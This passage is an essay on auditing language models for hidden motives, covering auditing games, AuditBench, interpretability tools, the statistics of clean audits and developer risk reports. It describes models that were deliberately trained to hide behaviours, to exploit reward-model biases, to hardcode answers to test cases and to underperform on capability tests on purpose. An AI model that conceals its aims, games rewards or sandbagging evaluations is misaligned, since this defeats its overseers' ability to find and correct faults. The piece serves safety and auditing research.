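Marks and colleagues used the other five biases as a check. The model acted on these too, although nobody had rewarded it for them, which suggests that it had learned a general motive and not just 47 separate habits. To win, an investigator had to find the motive behind the odd behaviours, not just list them.

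Four teams that knew nothing about this training tried to find the motive. The three that could examine the weights and search the training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tried to trick the model into revealing the motive, and searched the training data.

The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its loss doesn't show whether inspecting the model or having the data mattered. Later work suggests it was the data. Anthropic now says that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data behind it. An auditor who finds an article listing the model's biases doesn't need to examine any activations to identify them.

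In a follow-up, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play the same game many times. The agent could win when it had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but it failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may essentially be a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would still be useful to a developer, who has the training data. Outside auditors usually don't have that data, even when they have the weights.

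### Finding the motive without the training data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game to test whether an NLA, which turns activations into text, could reveal the motive directly. They trained the NLA and an SAE only on generic text. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. It succeeded if its report established that the model under investigation knew its odd behaviours exploited documented flaws in reward models.

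Without the training data, the investigator won between 12 and 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, it got the model to do something odd, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then read the NLA's texts for the reply. Some of these texts, most often those from just before the reply began, described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the odd behaviours.

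In this game, inspection helped more with explaining odd behaviours than with finding them, since the investigator did not find significantly more of them with the NLA.

An investigator that fails at least 85 percent of the time is still a poor one, and some features of the experiment may have helped it:

- The researchers read the layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them. In a real audit, nobody would know which layer to choose.
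- The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the invented documents. An auditor would do the same with a real model, but this helps only if the model can put its motive into words.
- Another Claude model graded the reports. The researchers had changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They may be right, but the change favours the kind of evidence that an NLA provides.

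The NLA raised the investigator's success rate when the investigator could also search all the training data. When it could search only the first-stage text, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The investigator did better with this text alone than with all the data, because it expected bad behaviour to come from later training and searched mainly there when it could.

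### When prompting did better

A single model with a single motive is a small sample. To compare tools more widely, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 target models of *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

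Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, acted as the investigator. It had 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

| What the investigator could use | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
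| Chat, and choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the model in an unusual position, where it may reveal what it has learned to conceal as an assistant. They don't inspect its internals. One target, for example, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write a user's message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the target treated people from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that read or alter activations helped.

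The three best results used a large and varied set of prompts written by another model. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The techniques also require more control over the input than a chat window gives, so an outside auditor may not be able to use them on a commercial model.

The internal tools helped most on targets that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On targets that had the same secrecy training but had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. On targets with the stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

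Extra information can do harm if the investigator uses it badly. Steering towards honesty made some models falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the investigator wasted effort on these leads. In another case, the SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, because the target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. It also had trouble using evidence from outputs. When summaries of conversations described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, it mistook this for flattery.

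Sheshadri and colleagues think the choice of supporting software may matter less as investigators become more capable. That seems likely, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and more than a year old. Their comparison also came before NLAs, so it doesn't show how NLAs compare with the best prompting tools. And it was about finding out what a model does, while the game with the chocolate recipes is about finding out why. Methods based on outputs are probably better at the first task than at the second.

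Internal tools did help with some targets. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version, ordinary chat revealed this in 1 of 16 attempts, and adding an SAE raised the number to 8. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15.

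Outputs are less useful when a model is hiding an ability. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on capability tests. A model that convincingly imitates a weaker one gives the same answers the weaker one would, so the investigator needs evidence beyond those answers.

### How far planted motives resemble natural ones

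These success rates all concern secrets that researchers deliberately planted in models, and there is reason to think that such secrets are easier to find than ones that arise naturally. A short round of training on one theme changes a small part of a model's internals, and researchers have shown that they can read the change. If a motive developed gradually throughout training, its traces might be more spread out.

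The invented Oxford paper also gave the chocolate model a term for its behaviour, which is partly why the NLA could write "known reward model biases". A natural motive may not correspond to any phrase in the training text. Anthropic adds that the data responsible for a natural motive may be extremely rare, or that no particular data may be responsible, in which case even an auditor with all the documents would have no source to find.

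In another respect, planted secrets are harder to find than real faults. AuditBench's targets often revealed their secrets when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. A fault in a model without such training may not be hidden. For example, the faults that Anthropic blamed for the attacks by its models were visible in the transcripts to anyone who looked. Real misbehaviour may also lack the single right answer that an auditing game always has.

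In AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of targets and 22.2 percent on the hardest, averaged over all tools, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group future models will resemble most, so a tool's success rate in one game is weak evidence of how well it would work on another model.

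Inspection has also helped with natural faults, such as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answering in Russian. But such successes don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural faults inspection has missed.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an audit would find such a motive 15 percent of the time and never report one that isn't there. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a motive, and the audit finds 15 of them. The other 985 models pass, including 85 that have a motive. A clean audit therefore lowers the probability of a hidden motive only from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent.

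If *p* is the probability before the audit and *d* is the detection rate, the probability after a clean result is

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

With *p* at 10 percent, this gives:

| Detection rate | Probability of a hidden motive after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 91% | 1.0% |

To bring the probability down to 1 percent, the audit would have to find about 91 percent of hidden motives. Someone who initially put the probability at 50 percent would need a detection rate of about 99 percent. The best tool in AuditBench reached 58 percent with ten guesses per attempt.

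Repeating the audit many times would probably uncover the chocolate model's motive, because the 12 to 15 percent is a success rate over repeated runs on that one model. If each run had an independent 15 percent chance of finding the motive, the chance that 29 runs would all miss it would be below 1 percent. But the 12 to 15 percent isn't the share of all hidden motives that the method can find.

Suppose instead that half of all hidden motives show up in 30 percent of runs and the other half never do, perhaps because the NLA reads the wrong layer. The average detection rate is still 15 percent. Repeating the audit would eventually find every motive in the first half but none in the second, so the probability of a hidden motive could not fall below about 5.3 percent, however many runs found nothing. AuditBench found similarly large differences in detection rates. With ordinary chat, the investigator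 identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Using a different kind of tool may therefore add more than repeating the same audit.

The calculation also assumes no false alarms. All of AuditBench's targets have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would report one in an ordinary model. Suppose 5 percent of models without a motive set off an alarm. Among the 1,000 models, there would be 45 false alarms and 15 real ones, so only a quarter of the alarms would be right. This is less of a problem than it seems, because an alarm gives the auditor something specific to test, whereas a clean result doesn't.

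A clean record in behavioural tests is easier to interpret than a clean inspection. After 3,000 random applications without a failure, the bank's investigator can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for applications of that kind. She can't calculate a similar limit for hidden motives, because she would need to know how often inspection detects motives that arise naturally, and so far researchers have measured that rate only for planted ones.

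### What researchers expect from interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the most hopeful position in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that a model that deceives people may behave well whenever anyone is watching, so its outputs can't rule out deception. He wanted something like a medical scan for models, which developers would use before release to look for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, and again to see whether attempts to correct them had worked. He thought extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, which left little time. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems".

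That date is now weeks away. Judging by the auditing games, the goal is not close. An investigator with an NLA usually missed the chocolate model's motive, and in AuditBench the internal tools on average made the hardest targets slightly harder to audit. But those experiments used fairly small models as investigators, and success rates could rise quickly as investigators improve. The NLA result is also progress, because the investigator did not have the training data that earlier successes had needed.

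The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that the title would probably remain true. Current methods leave unexplained errors, and a dangerous mechanism could be in the part they miss. Researchers have no agreed way to prove that something is absent from a model. More capable models might also learn to evade the tools. Behavioural tests have serious weaknesses too, so Nanda would keep interpretability as one of several layers of protection, since one layer may catch a problem that another misses.

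Nanda has since gone further. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that he thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda says in remarks quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he doesn't expect researchers to understand enough for the "robust guarantees" some people want, but he thinks the field has already produced tools that are useful for safety.

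Amodei and Nanda are partly answering different questions. Amodei asks whether inspection can detect most problems, while Nanda asks whether it can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, which is a higher standard. But Nanda's objections apply directly to deception, which is Amodei's main example of why inspection is necessary and where a missed case could matter most.

Google DeepMind's team changed its research to match this view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged its progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations using few features. It was unclear what a better score meant for making models safe. The team learned more from practical tests, such as comparing SAE features with simple probes.

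The team now starts with a "proxy task", a measurable problem on current models that stands in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would make the researchers believe they had made progress on the real goal. They also favour what the post's summary calls "method minimalism", trying prompting, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought before inventing anything more complicated. AuditBench's results support trying the simpler methods first.

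*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses Anthropic's attempt to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example, arguing that simple steering can be more effective than complex methods. The intervention was useful, but the post overstates the result. It claims that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and that interpretability researchers fixed this. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the model's good behaviour.

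One commenter on the post objects that people rarely know in advance how an important discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work in this way. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that a tool which describes a model's internals in words can invent the thoughts it is meant to monitor, and that researchers should either commit to understanding the model or admit that they are improving a score. Yogesh is right about invented thoughts, as the work on NLAs shows. But researchers have more than these two options, because an intervention can show that a partial explanation is correct without anyone understanding the rest of the model.

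Others still want to reverse-engineer models completely. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to Google DeepMind's change of course in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that this work is still making progress, with researchers finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously. OpenAI's small models with few connections are part of that work, which would be easier if Goodfire is right that neurons are mostly readable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field with examples of discoveries about how models work that led to better designs. These are good reasons to fund the research, but better designs aren't evidence that anyone can detect a model's hidden motives.

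The clean-audit problem is the best argument for full reverse-engineering. A probe for deception detects patterns like those in its training examples and may miss a new kind. If researchers could account for everything that a model computes, a hidden motive would have to appear somewhere in the account. Google DeepMind's team argues that near-complete understanding still seems far away, while partial understanding is already useful. It doesn't claim that full reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop trying. Even if full reverse-engineering eventually succeeds, an auditor who has to assess a model now can use only existing methods.

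### How developers use this evidence

Anthropic used steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In all three audits, inspection gave Anthropic reasons to trust a reassuring result less or to look further. It makes sense to accept weaker evidence for this purpose than for declaring a model safe, because a false alarm wastes time, while a false reassurance could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

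Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other risks, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a personal blog.

Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, what it knows about how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

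Several weak pieces of evidence can reasonably be combined into a strong conclusion if they are independent, but here they may not be. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If earlier models also behaved well because they recognised tests, Anthropic's experience with them and its assessment of the new ones could both be misleading for the same reason. Internal readings could help reduce this dependence, because they don't rely on the model behaving naturally. But a model's activations may also differ between tests and real use.

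METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

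METR's review was relatively light, and Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. The criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it. The agreement that risk is low is less reassuring than it might be, because limited capabilities are a temporary reason for confidence. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on evidence about what their models are trying to do, and METR found that part of the argument inadequate.

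### Hypotheses, findings and certificates

Inspection is already worth using to suggest hypotheses. It led researchers to the training data behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers and gave the auditors of the chocolate model an idea that conversations rarely produced. A wrong hypothesis does limited damage if someone tests it, but it still takes up time, as it did when AuditBench's investigator pursued false confessions. An investigator should therefore usually start with transcripts and varied prompts. If the bank's model rejects applicants for no apparent reason, and a few hundred altered forms haven't revealed a pattern, reading its activations is a sensible next step.

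Supporting a finding requires more than a single reading from a probe or an NLA, which is weak evidence. An intervention with a matched control is much stronger evidence, especially if it changes the output in a specific way the investigator predicted, as swapping Texas for California did. Agreement from a behavioural test strengthens the finding further, because behavioural tests can go wrong for different reasons. Suppose changing the district on the form alters the bank's decisions, and suppressing the model's guess about ethnic background removes most of that effect, while suppressing a control pattern doesn't. The applicant's lawyer would then have better evidence about the cause than she could normally get about a human loan officer.

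Nobody can yet use inspection to certify that a model is safe. Auditors would need a high detection rate for the relevant kind of fault, measured on models similar to the one they are certifying, and a known false-alarm rate. Neither the auditing game nor AuditBench comes close to providing this evidence for hidden motives in general.

Certifying that a model is free of one well-defined fault is a more realistic aim. Suppose the bank's auditors report that they found no sign of the model using ethnic background. The bank could ask them to test their method on 40 copies of the model, 20 of which the bank's engineers have secretly trained to penalise minority applicants by various means. If the auditors identified 19 of the 20 and flagged none of the others, their report on the real model would deserve some weight, although that model might still discriminate in a way the engineers had not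 thought of. If they identified only three, the bank would learn very little from their finding nothing in the real model.
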